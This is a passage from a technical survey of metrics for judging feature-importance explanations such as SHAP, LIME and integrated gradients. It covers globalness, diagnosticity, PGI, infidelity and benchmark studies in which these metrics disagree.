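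With five examples per explanation, an explainer called RIF, which suppresses examples that influence many predictions, had an overlap of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for influence functions, the standard method. Nematov and colleagues then planted rules in a set of text messages, such as "all French messages are spam", and checked whether explanations of the affected messages returned examples covered by the rule. About 80% of the examples from influence functions were covered, but only 30% of RIF's were, because RIF had suppressed many of the examples that revealed the rule. The overlap scores came from photographs and the rule test from text, so the results don't show a direct trade-off on one dataset, but they do show how an explainer can become more distinctive by leaving out something important.

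Overlap can also compare importance vectors if we replace the examples with the top-k features. With k = 1, A's top feature is x1 for both rows in the worked example, so its overlap is 1. B's top feature is x2 for one row and x1 for the other, so its overlap is 0.

### Variety as complexity

In *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) argue that, among equally faithful explainers, they would choose the one whose explanations vary least across the dataset. They call this property globalness. Their argument extends the general preference for the simpler of two equally accurate models. They regard an explainer as an approximation of the model, and consider that approximation more complex if it needs a different explanation for every row.

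A compliance officer can review three explanations that each cover many rows more easily than 10,000 unique ones. Repeated explanations also make an explainer's consistency easier to check, as Dasgupta and colleagues found. How much detail an explainer can safely leave out depends on where people will use it. In their example, an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

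A single simple explanation may not suit everyone. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), which looks for one set of features to explain a model everywhere, gives the example of a loan model where income might be enough to explain one applicant's result. Income could be a poor explanation of the whole model if the model's decisions depend on combinations of features.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) propose a compromise called R-LOCO. They argue that SHAP and LIME can assign importance to features that have no effect near a given row, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact. R-LOCO divides the possible inputs into regions where similar features matter, calculates importances within each region, and explains each row by the region it belongs to. For the lender that considers length of employment only for applicants under 25,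 this could give one explanation for those applicants and another for everyone else.

### How Wasserstein Globalness works

Hill and colleagues measure globalness by comparing an explainer's importance vectors with a reference set that is as spread out as possible. The calculation has five steps:

1. Explain a sample of rows and collect the importance vectors.
2. Subtract their average from each vector, so that only their spread matters.
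3. Draw reference vectors evenly from a ball centred on zero. Its radius is the length of the longest importance vector from any explainer in the comparison.
4. Find the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors.
5. Divide by the distance for an explainer that gives every row the same explanation.

The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move material from one place to another. If each set of vectors were a pile of sand, the distance would measure the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. In symbols:

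Gₚ = min ( E[ d(φ, u)ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

Here φ is a centred importance vector, u is a reference vector and d is the distance between them. The minimum is over all ways of matching the two sets of vectors. Hill and colleagues use p = 2 and Euclidean distance. After step 5, an explainer whose explanations never vary scores 1, and one whose explanations fill the ball evenly scores 0.

For the two worked rows, the longest vector is (4, 0, 0), so the radius is 4. Centring moves A's vectors to zero, and the average squared distance from zero to a random point in the ball is 3/5 × 16 = 9.6. B's vectors become (−1.5, 1.5, 0) and (1.5, −1.5, 0). The optimal transport plan matches each of them with the nearer half of the ball, at an average squared distance of 7.74. B's globalness is therefore √(7.74/9.6) = 0.90, compared with 1 for A. Because two vectors can't fill a ball, no explainer could score below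 0.875 on a two-row table.

### Six requirements for a measure of globalness

Hill and colleagues designed the measure to meet six requirements:

- **Non-negativity:** The score is never below 0.
- **Continuity:** A very small change in the distribution of explanations changes the score only slightly.
- **Convexity:** Pooling two groups of explanations can't produce a higher score than the weighted average of the groups' scores.
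- **Minimum:** The score is 0 only when the centred explanations have the same distribution as the reference set.
- **Maximum:** No explainer scores higher than one that gives every row the same explanation.
- **Sensitivity to distance:** Shifting or reflecting all the explanations together leaves the score unchanged, but changing the distances between them can change it.

Entropy fails the last requirement because it ignores the distance between explanations, just as it ignores the distance between probing rows. Suppose half the rows get the explanation (1, 0, 0) and half get (0.99, 0.01, 0). The entropy is 0.693 nats, even though the two explanations are almost identical. It would be the same if the second half got (0, 1, 0).

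Hill and colleagues show that entropy can miss a change in the distance between explanations. In their example, each explanation is a single number, and the explanations form two clusters, around −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moves the clusters to 12 and 3, which narrows the gap between them from 15 to 9. Wasserstein Globalness rises from 0.43 to 0.60, while entropy stays at 2.09. Reflecting or shifting the original clusters changes neither score.

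Hill and colleagues give proofs that their measure meets all six requirements, but those for convexity and the maximum don't account for the centring in step 2. For the worked rows (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, −2), B is (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0). These vectors lie at opposite edges of the ball, where the average squared distance is 13.6, so B scores √(13.6/9.6) = 1.19. B ranks as more global than A, although its two explanations are opposites. This is most likely to happen when explanations fall into a few widely separated clusters, and a score above 1 is a clear sign of it.

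Scores also depend on which explainers are in the comparison. Adding an explainer that returned 10 times B's output would widen the ball and raise B's score on the original two rows from 0.90 to 0.97. In Hill and colleagues' tests, a wider ball raised the scores but kept the explainers in the same order. Users who care only about feature rankings can avoid the problem by measuring the distance between two explanations as the number of feature pairs they order differently.

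### Choosing between equally faithful explainers

Hill and colleagues compared globalness with faithfulness on two datasets. One held 170 people's answers to a 54-question survey about their relationships, which a neural network used to predict divorce with 98.5% accuracy. The other held health data on 3,329 patients, and a network used 27 features to predict type 2 diabetes.

The explainers included gradients, integrated gradients, a fast version of SHAP, and SAGE, which produces a single importance vector for the whole dataset. Hill and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad-style smoothing to several explainers at different noise levels. They measured faithfulness with infidelity and with two curves, similar to insertion and deletion, that track how often the model keeps its original prediction as features are restored or removed.

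More smoothing increased globalness, which approached 1 at the highest setting. On the divorce data, more global explainers such as SAGE generally did better on infidelity and the deletion-style curve. A nearly linear model would produce this pattern on infidelity, because its slopes hardly change from row to row. In the worked model, A has perfect infidelity and maximum globalness.

Hill and colleagues find the explainers with similarly high faithfulness and then choose the most global. The clearest example is on images of handwritten digits, where four explainers scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on the insertion-style curve. They would choose SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1 because it was the most global of the four. The same comparison can help a user choose the noise level.

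Using globalness to choose between equally faithful explainers requires deciding how close faithfulness scores must be to count as equal. On the divorce data, the standard errors for the deletion-style curve were between 2.6 and 4.2 points, so a gap of two or three points between explainers could easily be chance. The standard errors for globalness were at most 0.011. Globalness can therefore separate explainers that the faithfulness test can't, but its precision doesn't make up for the uncertainty in the faithfulness scores.

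Smoothing can also make an explanation more global by making it less relevant. Hill and colleagues standardised the columns, so a noise level of 10 produces copies far from any real patient. The average explanation for these copies is a poor guide to how the model treats real patients.

Hill and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which correct explanations have to vary between rows. It had two equal clusters of rows, each containing two classes. One feature separated the classes in the first cluster, and a different feature separated them in the second. They made the boundaries increasingly jagged, retrained the network each time, and checked how often each explainer ranked the right feature first. Integrated gradients was the most accurate, and its globalness was the closest to that of the correct explanations. SAGE did badly because it ranks the same feature first for every row, which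 can be right for only one of the clusters.

In that experiment, one of the least global explainers was the best. Knowing how much the correct explanations varied helped explain the result, but a user with a real dataset wouldn't know this.

### Variation between rows and variation between runs

Explanations can also differ because the explainer is random. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan refusal from the German Credit data. In one run of SHAP, the top-ranked features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same applicant and model, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

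The runs differed because SHAP fills in absent features with values from a random sample of background rows. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows, ran SHAP five times on each prediction and compared every pair of runs. They counted a pair as disagreeing if its top three features differed by more than a threshold taken from slightly shuffled rankings. The threshold works out at about 0.3, and replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, so a pair disagrees if even one feature is different.

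For a neural network called FT-Transformer, which had the highest rates of the five models tested, the results were:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
| --- | --- |
| German Credit | 28% |
| Pima diabetes | 30% |
| Census income | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, but the Euclidean distance between the vectors almost never exceeded its random threshold. When several features have similar importances, tiny changes can reorder them. Rankings were not always stable for confident predictions either.

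SHAP gave the most stable rankings of any explainer tested in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), so other explainers may vary more.

Randomness of this kind inflates measures of diversity across a dataset. If an explainer estimated A with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each entry, each entry's variance across rows would be 0.25, even though the correct explanation never changes. To correct for this, a user can explain each row several times and subtract the average variance between runs from the variance between rows. For rankings, a user can compare the overlap between two runs on one row with the overlap between different rows. If the overlaps are about equal, the apparent variety is mostly noise.

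Removing the noise doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a summary made of cluster centres, which made the results much more stable. But on Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of the top-three lists differed from those calculated with the full background. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with the summary and 6% with random samples. Hwang and colleagues point out that the summary defines a different set of Shapley values from the full background.

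### How random explanations score

The next table compares five explainers on an example dataset of 1,000 rows, in which x1 and x2 follow bell curves. The random explainer draws each vector from the same ball as the reference set. The figures are approximate.

| Explainer | Variance across rows | Overlap of the top feature | Globalness | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, as slopes |
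| (0, 0, 4) for every row | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Yes, as contributions |
| B, shuffled among the rows | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.73 | No |
| Random vectors | 9.5 | 0.33 | 0 | No |

Random vectors are the most diverse on every measure and also satisfy the separability axiom. Their overlap falls as the number of features grows. In a table with 23 columns, two random sets of three features have an average overlap of only 0.08.

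A correct explainer often can't match that diversity. B always gives the unused x3 an importance of 0, so its vectors lie in a flat disc inside the ball, and its globalness can't fall below √(1/3), about 0.58. More generally, if m of d features have the same importance in every row, the lowest possible globalness is √(m/d). In the worked model, an explainer could score lower only by varying x3's importance from row to row.

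At the other extreme, preferring global explanations doesn't separate explainer A from one that always credits the unused feature x3. Hill and colleagues avoid this mistake by considering faithfulness first. Using globalness alone would also violate Rawal and colleagues' requirement of local contextualization.

Diversity measures cannot establish faithfulness because they use only the collection of explanations, and faithfulness depends on which explanation belongs to which row and on what the model does with that row. Shuffling B leaves the set of vectors unchanged, along with its variance, overlap and globalness, but gives most applicants somebody else's explanation. If the rows (0.5, 3, 0.5) and (2, 0, 2) swap explanations, the faithfulness correlation falls from 1 to −0.19 for both.

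Diversity can still expose some errors when the type of explanation is known. A supposed SHAP explainer that returned the same vector for applicants with probabilities of 10% and 90% would certainly be wrong, because it would break SHAP's adding-up rule. Identical vectors from Gradients could be correct if the output were log-odds, as A shows.

When two explainers are about equally faithful, a diversity score can also help a user choose between them, but the better choice depends on the purpose. A bank that wants a short description of its model for a regulator might prefer the more global explainer. For letters to individual applicants, low globalness is useful only if the differences between the letters reflect differences in how the model treated the applicants, and checking this requires a faithfulness test on each row.

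## Do the metrics agree, and do they catch bad explanations?

SHAP came first on most of Sithakoul and colleagues' datasets, but on Agarwal and colleagues' credit data its PGI was barely better than that of random importances. Because an explainer's ranking can depend on the metric, the metrics need testing too. Researchers check whether different metrics rank the same explanations in the same order, usually with a rank correlation. They also produce explanations that are almost certainly bad, by adding noise to the importances, shuffling them or replacing them with random numbers, and check whether these score worse.

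### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, quantified the second check for text classifiers, where the features are words. On one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked ablation first of four explainers and LIME last. Another metric, which counts how many top-ranked words must be removed to change the predicted class, ranked LIME first and ablation last.

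To decide which metrics to trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P( F scores u better than v | u is more faithful than v )

where u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. Nobody can usually be sure which of two explanations is more faithful, so they paired the output of a real explainer (u) with random numbers between 0 and 1 (v). A few random explanations may happen to be better than the real ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is true of less than 5% of pairs, the estimate of D is off by less than 5 percentage points.

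They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text collections and two models, the pretrained language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network. These are the averages:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity, as a correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
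| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Most of the failures in the last row are ties, which makes the metric uninformative rather than misleading. Removing one word rarely changes the class, so the real explanation and the random one usually both score 0, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because each needs at most five extra runs of the model. The two correlation metrics need one run per word, which came to 193 runs on long film reviews. On a table with 20 columns, they would need only 20 runs, so the advantage mostly disappears.

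Diagnosticity also depends on which explainer is treated as faithful. On the worked row, (0.5, 3, 0.5), explanation B (the contributions) ranks x2 first, which is the best possible choice for comprehensiveness with k = 1. A random explanation also ranks x2 first a third of the time, so B scores higher in two-thirds of comparisons and ties in the rest. Explanation A (the coefficients) ranks x1 first, so it scores higher only when the random explanation ranks x3 first, and lower when the random explanation ranks x2 first. The metric's diagnosticity on this row is therefore 67% if B is treated as the faithful explanation and 33% if A is, although both correctly describe the model.

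### The first comparison on tables

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) at the bank Capital One ran an early comparison of this kind on tabular classifiers. They used one synthetic table and four public ones: Adult, German Credit, Spambase (4,601 emails with 57 features) and a human activity dataset with 561 features. They trained a linear model and a three-layer neural network on each.

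They explained the predictions with Deep SHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. Each explainer ran with four baselines:

- the median of each column
- a sample of the training rows
- five rows of the opposite class
- the five nearest rows

Barr and colleagues used a random explainer as a lower limit. With three repeats of everything, there were 39 sets of explanations to rank for each neural network. There were 42 for the linear models, because the true contributions (coefficient × value) were added.

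Three metrics ranked these sets. The first was PGI, computed by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to numerical columns and flipping each discrete column with a 30% chance. The second was the area under the ablation curve, which tracks how the model's performance changes as features are removed in order of importance. The third was bottleneck distance, which compares the explanations with one another without perturbing anything.

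In the first experiment, Barr and colleagues took the true contributions for the synthetic table's logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the rows, from none to all. More shuffling means more rows with somebody else's explanation, so a working metric should get steadily worse. Only the area under the ablation curve did. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half the rows had been shuffled, and PGI went up and down. (Barr was also one of the researchers behind *BASED-XAI*, which developed the winning metric's checks, and the test covered one table and one model.)

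The second experiment compared the rankings on all five tables. Barr and colleagues report little consensus under any of the three rank-correlation formulas they used. They call this disagreement "a wake-up call to the XAI community" (XAI is explainable AI).

The paper's list of the top three explanations under each metric shows more agreement. PGI and the ablation curve ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five tables. Eleven of these fifteen places went to explanations with the opposite-class baseline and four to those with the training-row baseline. The two metrics must therefore have disagreed further down the ranking, where disagreement matters less to a user choosing an explainer. Bottleneck distance was the outlier, with only four of its fifteen top-three places matching theirs.

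### Why PGI missed the shuffled rows

Barr and colleagues don't explain why PGI fails the shuffling test, but the worked model suggests a reason. The explanations in that test were contributions, whereas PGI measures slopes because it adds equal noise to the features. In a linear model, every row has the same slopes. If one applicant's explanation names x1 and another's names x2, swapping the explanations still adds noise to x1 for one applicant and to x2 for the other, so the average PGI stays the same.

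The next table shows this for the rows (0.5, 3, 0.5) and (2, 0, 2), whose contributions are (1, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 0). The scores are averages over the two rows. PGI uses a shift of −0.1 and k = 1, as does comprehensiveness, and infidelity uses noise with a variance of 0.01 on the log-odds.

| Metric | Good score | Right explanations | Swapped explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI | High | 0.017 | 0.017 |
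| Infidelity | Low | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.687 | 0.075 |
| Faithfulness correlation | High | 1 | −0.19 |

PGI and infidelity can't detect the swap. On the log-odds of any linear model, shuffling contributions among any set of rows leaves average infidelity unchanged. The metrics that replace features with a baseline detect the swap easily, because x2 is far from its mean in the first row and at its mean in the second.

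This makes PGI a poor check on contributions, but not necessarily on slopes. The shuffling test can't show whether PGI is a poor check on slopes for a linear model, because explanation A is the same for every row and shuffling it changes nothing.

### Bottleneck distance and the crowd

Bottleneck distance comes from topology, the study of shapes that survive stretching. Barr and colleagues treat an explainer's importance vectors as a cloud of points, one per row. They then proceed as follows:

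1. Sort the points by the model's prediction and cut them into overlapping slices.
2. Group similar vectors within each slice, and link groups that share rows, which produces a network.
3. Record the predictions at which each branch or loop of the network begins and ends.
4. Match these records with those of another explainer and measure how far apart they are.
5. Average an explainer's distance to all the others. The lowest average wins.

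The metric is attractive because SHAP values and gradients can have different units and still form similar shapes. But the calculation ignores what the model does with a feature. An explainer ranks highest by resembling the other candidates, so if most of them are bad in the same way, a bad one will probably come first. With only two candidates, the metric can't rank one above the other, because each is equally far from the other. Barr and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

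The bottleneck distance also can't detect an explainer that consistently names the wrong column. If an explainer for the worked model always gave x1's contribution to its unused copy, x3, its cloud would have exactly the same shape as B's, with the x3 axis in place of the x1 axis. The bottleneck distance between the two clouds would therefore be 0.

Barr and colleagues suspect that the metric reacts late to shuffling because they chose the number of slices that gave the most stable networks overall, which made the metric less sensitive. Networks built from explanations with a quarter or half of the rows shuffled looked almost the same as the original network.

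### Spoiled explanations on thirteen real tables

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) reports a larger test of this kind. It used 13 public tabular datasets, eight for classification and five for regression, with four kinds of model and 20 random splits of each dataset. The test covered SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw one curve per feature to show how the model's output changes with that feature's value.

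They also proposed a metric, based on the idea that a good explanation should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions:

1. Explain a sample of training rows.
2. For each feature, sort these rows into 20 groups by the feature's value and average its importance in each group. This gives a curve.
3. For a new row, read each feature's value off its curve and add up the results.
4. Measure how well these sums match the model's outputs on unseen rows, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average.

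On the worked model's log-odds, B gives the curves 2·x1 and x2. Their sum plus a constant reproduces every prediction, so R² is 1. But the metric uses only real rows, so an explanation that moved x1's contributions to x3 would also score 1.

Selbæk and Hammer then damaged the curves. In some versions, they added random noise with a standard deviation of half, one or two times the curve's own spread. In another, they shuffled the curve's values, so that the effect of a high income might end up attached to a low one. They recorded how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

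| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation, a metric from 2020, did slightly better than the new metric, but the difference was not statistically significant. Infidelity detected noise well but scored the shuffled curves better than the intact ones about two-thirds of the time.

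Selbæk and Hammer say this happens because infidelity mostly tests the size of the importances, which shuffling preserves. The underlying cause is probably that they ran infidelity with Gaussian noise, which suits slopes, while the curves hold contributions. With this mismatch, shrinking the importances is the easiest way to improve the score. On the worked row, halving every entry of B lowers its infidelity from 0.05 to 0.025, and an explanation of (0, 0, 0) scores 0.05, the same as B. Added noise makes the importances larger, so infidelity gets worse. Shuffling doesn't make them larger, and reading values between the points of a jagged curve may even shrink them.

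Complexity and sparseness scores improve when an explanation concentrates importance on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of one feature at random, which improves both scores. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but some benchmarks report them alongside faithfulness metrics, which will mislead readers who take every good score as a sign of a better explanation.

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the row changes slightly, so it measures stability. It probably did well here because damaged curves are jagged, so a small step along one can change the importance a lot. A perfectly stable explanation can still be wrong, so detecting one kind of damage is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness. But if a metric scores damaged explanations above intact ones, that is strong evidence that it doesn't measure faithfulness, at least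 with those settings. Selbæk and Hammer make a similar point about their own metric, which works on curves and may have benefited from a test that damages curves.

### What a random explanation scores

Random explanations can score well above 0 for faithfulness. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), random importances scored 0.58 on one synthetic table, compared with 0.79 for both LIME and SHAP. On another, they scored 0.56, while the four real methods scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The margins of error on that table were between 0.06 and 0.10, so the metric hardly separated the real methods from random importances.

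*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found a chance level of about 0 on a different rank-based score. SHAP scored 0.626 and LIME 0.711 on a table of Californian house prices, and 0.290 and 0.313 on a table of wine quality. So a faithfulness score of 0.29 can be well above chance in one study, while 0.58 is chance in another. Readers can't tell which case applies when a benchmark leaves out a random explainer.

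### Settings that change the winner

Many of these metrics have settings that nobody has a principled way to choose. Barr and colleagues measured the effect on PGI by explaining the Spambase neural network with integrated gradients. With Gaussian noise, the baseline with the highest PGI depended on k:

| Top-ranked features perturbed | Best baseline |
| --- | --- |
| 11 or fewer | Opposite class |
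| 12 to 41 | Training rows |
| 42 or more | Column medians |

OpenXAI averages over every k, which produces a single winner, but the result still depends on how many values of k each baseline leads at.

The kind of noise mattered too. At one fixed k, Gaussian noise gave random explanations a higher PGI than integrated gradients with the median baseline. Perturbing each column according to its own distribution put the baselines in a different order. Most Spambase columns count how often a word appears, and most words are missing from most emails. When a column's median is 0, integrated gradients gives no importance to a missing word because the row equals the baseline there. Gaussian noise in effect adds a little of that word to the email, which may change the model's output a lot. The random explainer probably scored higher by selecting missing words that integrated gradients had correctly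 left out.

When Barr and colleagues removed the one-hot columns of categorical features separately, the model's performance rose and fell along the ablation curve instead of declining steadily. Grouping the columns by feature, as Hameed and colleagues recommend, made the decline much steadier.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies that evaluated explanations on tabular data in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They warn that fidelity results often change when researchers adjust the procedure. A published ranking may therefore reflect the test procedure more than the explainers. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which some metrics depended heavily on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented.

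### Comparisons across many datasets

Using many datasets reduces the risk that one unusual table skews the result, but it can't correct a setting that is wrong for all of them. In May 2026, Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification tables. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each table, then explained up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong.

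They grouped the models into ten bands by F1 score, a measure of classification quality. The table gives the range of the ten band averages on correctly classified rows. (Their own tables reverse the sign of the faithfulness estimate so that low is good; here high is good.)

| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | Selectivity (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
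| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

The faithfulness estimate separates the three explainers clearly. Selectivity, which tracks the model's output as features are removed in order of importance, barely separates them, with a largest gap of 0.041 between any two averages within a band. The two metrics also differ on second place, with Kernel SHAP ahead of LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten bands but behind it on selectivity in eight.

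Ablation's lead is unsurprising because the faithfulness estimate, like ablation, changes one feature at a time. Pereira and colleagues note this similarity and consider selectivity the fairer comparison for ablation.

LIME and Kernel SHAP may have scored low in large part because of their settings. LIME ran with a fixed kernel width σ of 0.1. Under the usual weighting formula, exp(−D²/σ²), a sample at a distance D of 0.5 from the row gets a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. In a table with 100 columns, changing each column by only 0.05 reaches that distance, so almost all samples would have negligible weight when LIME fits its surrogate. Kernel SHAP used 200 samples per row, although the tables had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. The usual rule of thumb, twice the number of features plus 2,048, gives more than ten times as many samples.

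So the faithfulness estimates could correctly reflect bad tuning of LIME and Kernel SHAP. Selectivity would then be the weaker metric, since it gave the badly tuned explanations nearly the same score as ablation. Alternatively, the three explainers may have agreed on the few most important features and differed on the rest, in which case their similar selectivity scores are correct. The benchmark didn't include a random explainer, which would have helped to decide between these readings.

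Sithakoul and colleagues' benchmark gives another view of how the metrics conflict. These are their results for a neural network that predicts diamond prices, which is a regression task:

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Monotonicity (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.884 | 0.102 | 0.825 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.825 |
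| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.975 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.773 | 0.102 | 0.775 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.700 |
| Gradients | 0.302 | 0.098 | 0.875 |

Gradients came last on faithfulness correlation by a wide margin, first on infidelity and second on monotonicity. The change from shares to slopes explains the faithfulness correlation result. The six infidelity scores all lie between 0.098 and 0.107, with a standard deviation of 0.003 or 0.004 across five runs, so most of the infidelity ranking could easily change in a new set of runs.

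Metrics sometimes conflict because a metric is computed differently for different explainers. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) tested LIME and SHAP on three models of the Adult census data. LIME scored higher on fidelity (0.96 to 0.98, against 0.61 to 0.88 for SHAP), but SHAP scored higher on AIX360's faithfulness metric (0.36 to 0.44, against 0.03 to 0.10 for LIME). LIME's fidelity is the accuracy of its surrogate on the samples the surrogate was fitted to. SHAP has no such surrogate in this test, so Naretto and colleagues built a simple model from its explanations, which is not part of SHAP as originally proposed, and measured the fidelity of that model instead.

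### Different explanations with the same score

Two explanations can also disagree and still get the same score. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that make predictions from several linked tables, such as a database of clinical trials. They computed one importance value per column for the whole database, using column ablation, two estimates of Shapley values, and mask learning, which searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions.

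They compared the rankings directly and with two fidelity scores, which resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Methods with similar rankings usually had similar fidelity, but methods with similar fidelity sometimes had different rankings. For a network that predicted the number of patients with serious side effects, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of only 0.68 on the top 20% of columns (1 is full agreement), but nearly the same fidelity. Different sets of columns can carry the same information, and a score for the set doesn't record which columns are in it.

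The methods generally agreed closely when the networks predicted a number, and less closely when the networks predicted a class. Ablation and the Shapley estimates often gave nearly the same ranking, and ablation was typically about nine times as fast as Kernel SHAP. The fidelity scores used the same replacement values as ablation and both Shapley estimates, which may have helped these three methods look alike. Mask learning used random replacements instead.

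### What a low correlation proves

Two metrics can measure the same quality and still correlate weakly if the explanations differ too little in that quality. Suppose each metric's score is the true quality plus independent noise. If the noise has the same variance as the true quality across explanations, the correlation between the two metrics' scores will be 0.5. If the noise has four times that variance, the correlation will be 0.2. This probably applies to the infidelity scores for the diamond data. Adding explanations that differ more in quality would raise the correlation without any change to the metrics.

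Agreement between metrics also depends on what is being ranked. Selbæk and Hammer compared their R² metric with others in two ways. With all tables, models and explainers pooled, its correlation with infidelity was 0.12. When they ranked only the four explainers for one model at a time, the average correlation was 0.43. Infidelity scores from different models are on different scales, and pooling them hid most of the agreement. In contrast, R²'s correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric fell from 0.63 when pooled to 0.45 when ranked per model. A user choosing an explainer for one model needs the per-model comparison.

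Their results also show that metrics can agree on which explanations are bad, a much easier task than choosing between SHAP and LIME, without agreeing on which is best. Faithfulness correlation and R² each scored intact explanations above damaged ones more than 96% of the time on average, yet the correlation between the two metrics over the four real explainers was 0.45.

High correlations need the same caution. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that process documents, found strong correlations among AOPC, the faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics and did not reliably distinguish between the explainers. This fits the evidence from tabular data that infidelity disagrees with the other metrics. But the four correlated metrics all remove features and measure how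 the output changes, so an unrealistic replacement value could distort all of them in the same direction. PGI and the ablation curve may have chosen the same top three explanations in Barr and colleagues' study for a similar reason.

Low correlation on its own is therefore a reason to investigate. Repeating the calculation with new random seeds shows how much of the disagreement is noise, and varying k, the baseline and the perturbation size shows how much comes from the settings. Including random and shuffled explanations shows whether either metric can detect explanations known to be wrong. Barr and colleagues ran a version of all three checks, and only the ablation curve passed the shuffling test. That test ruled out PGI for checking contributions on a linear model, which correlating PGI with another metric could not have done.

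## Is the disagreement measurement error or a difference in the question asked?

PGI's failure in the shuffling test may mean that it is a poor measure of faithfulness, or that it is a sound measure of a different property, which is how far the output moves when the top-ranked features all change by about the same amount. Most conflicts between metrics have the same two possible explanations.

Faithfulness metrics may disagree because they all measure a single property and some measure it badly, in which case researchers should look for the good metrics or combine several. Alternatively, the metrics may test different claims, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. Two metrics can then disagree without either being wrong, and an evaluator has to decide which claim matters before choosing a metric.

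### The case for a single property

Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity test assumes that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one, whichever metric is used. Rawal and colleagues likewise meant their three principles to apply to every metric. This position is reasonable because a metric that regularly scores shuffled explanations above intact ones is unlikely to be useful for anything.

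In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for one explanation that is best on ten metrics at once. Four of the metrics, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity, score the importance values. The other six, including deletion and insertion, score the ranking. They rewrite the first four as a correlation between the total importance of a set of features and the change in output when that set is removed. They prove that if one explanation had the highest possible correlation for every collection of sets, its ranking would also be the best on the other six metrics.

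The theorem assumes that such an explanation exists, but often it doesn't. In the earlier loan example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5.

- Removing credit history lowers the log-odds by 4 and removing delinquency lowers them by 3, so credit history needs the higher importance.
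- Removing use of credit lowers them by 4 and removing inquiries lowers them by 2.5, so use of credit needs the higher importance.
- Removing credit history and use of credit together still lowers them by only 4, while removing delinquency and inquiries together lowers them by 5.5. Delinquency and inquiries therefore need the higher total.

No importance vector can meet all three conditions.

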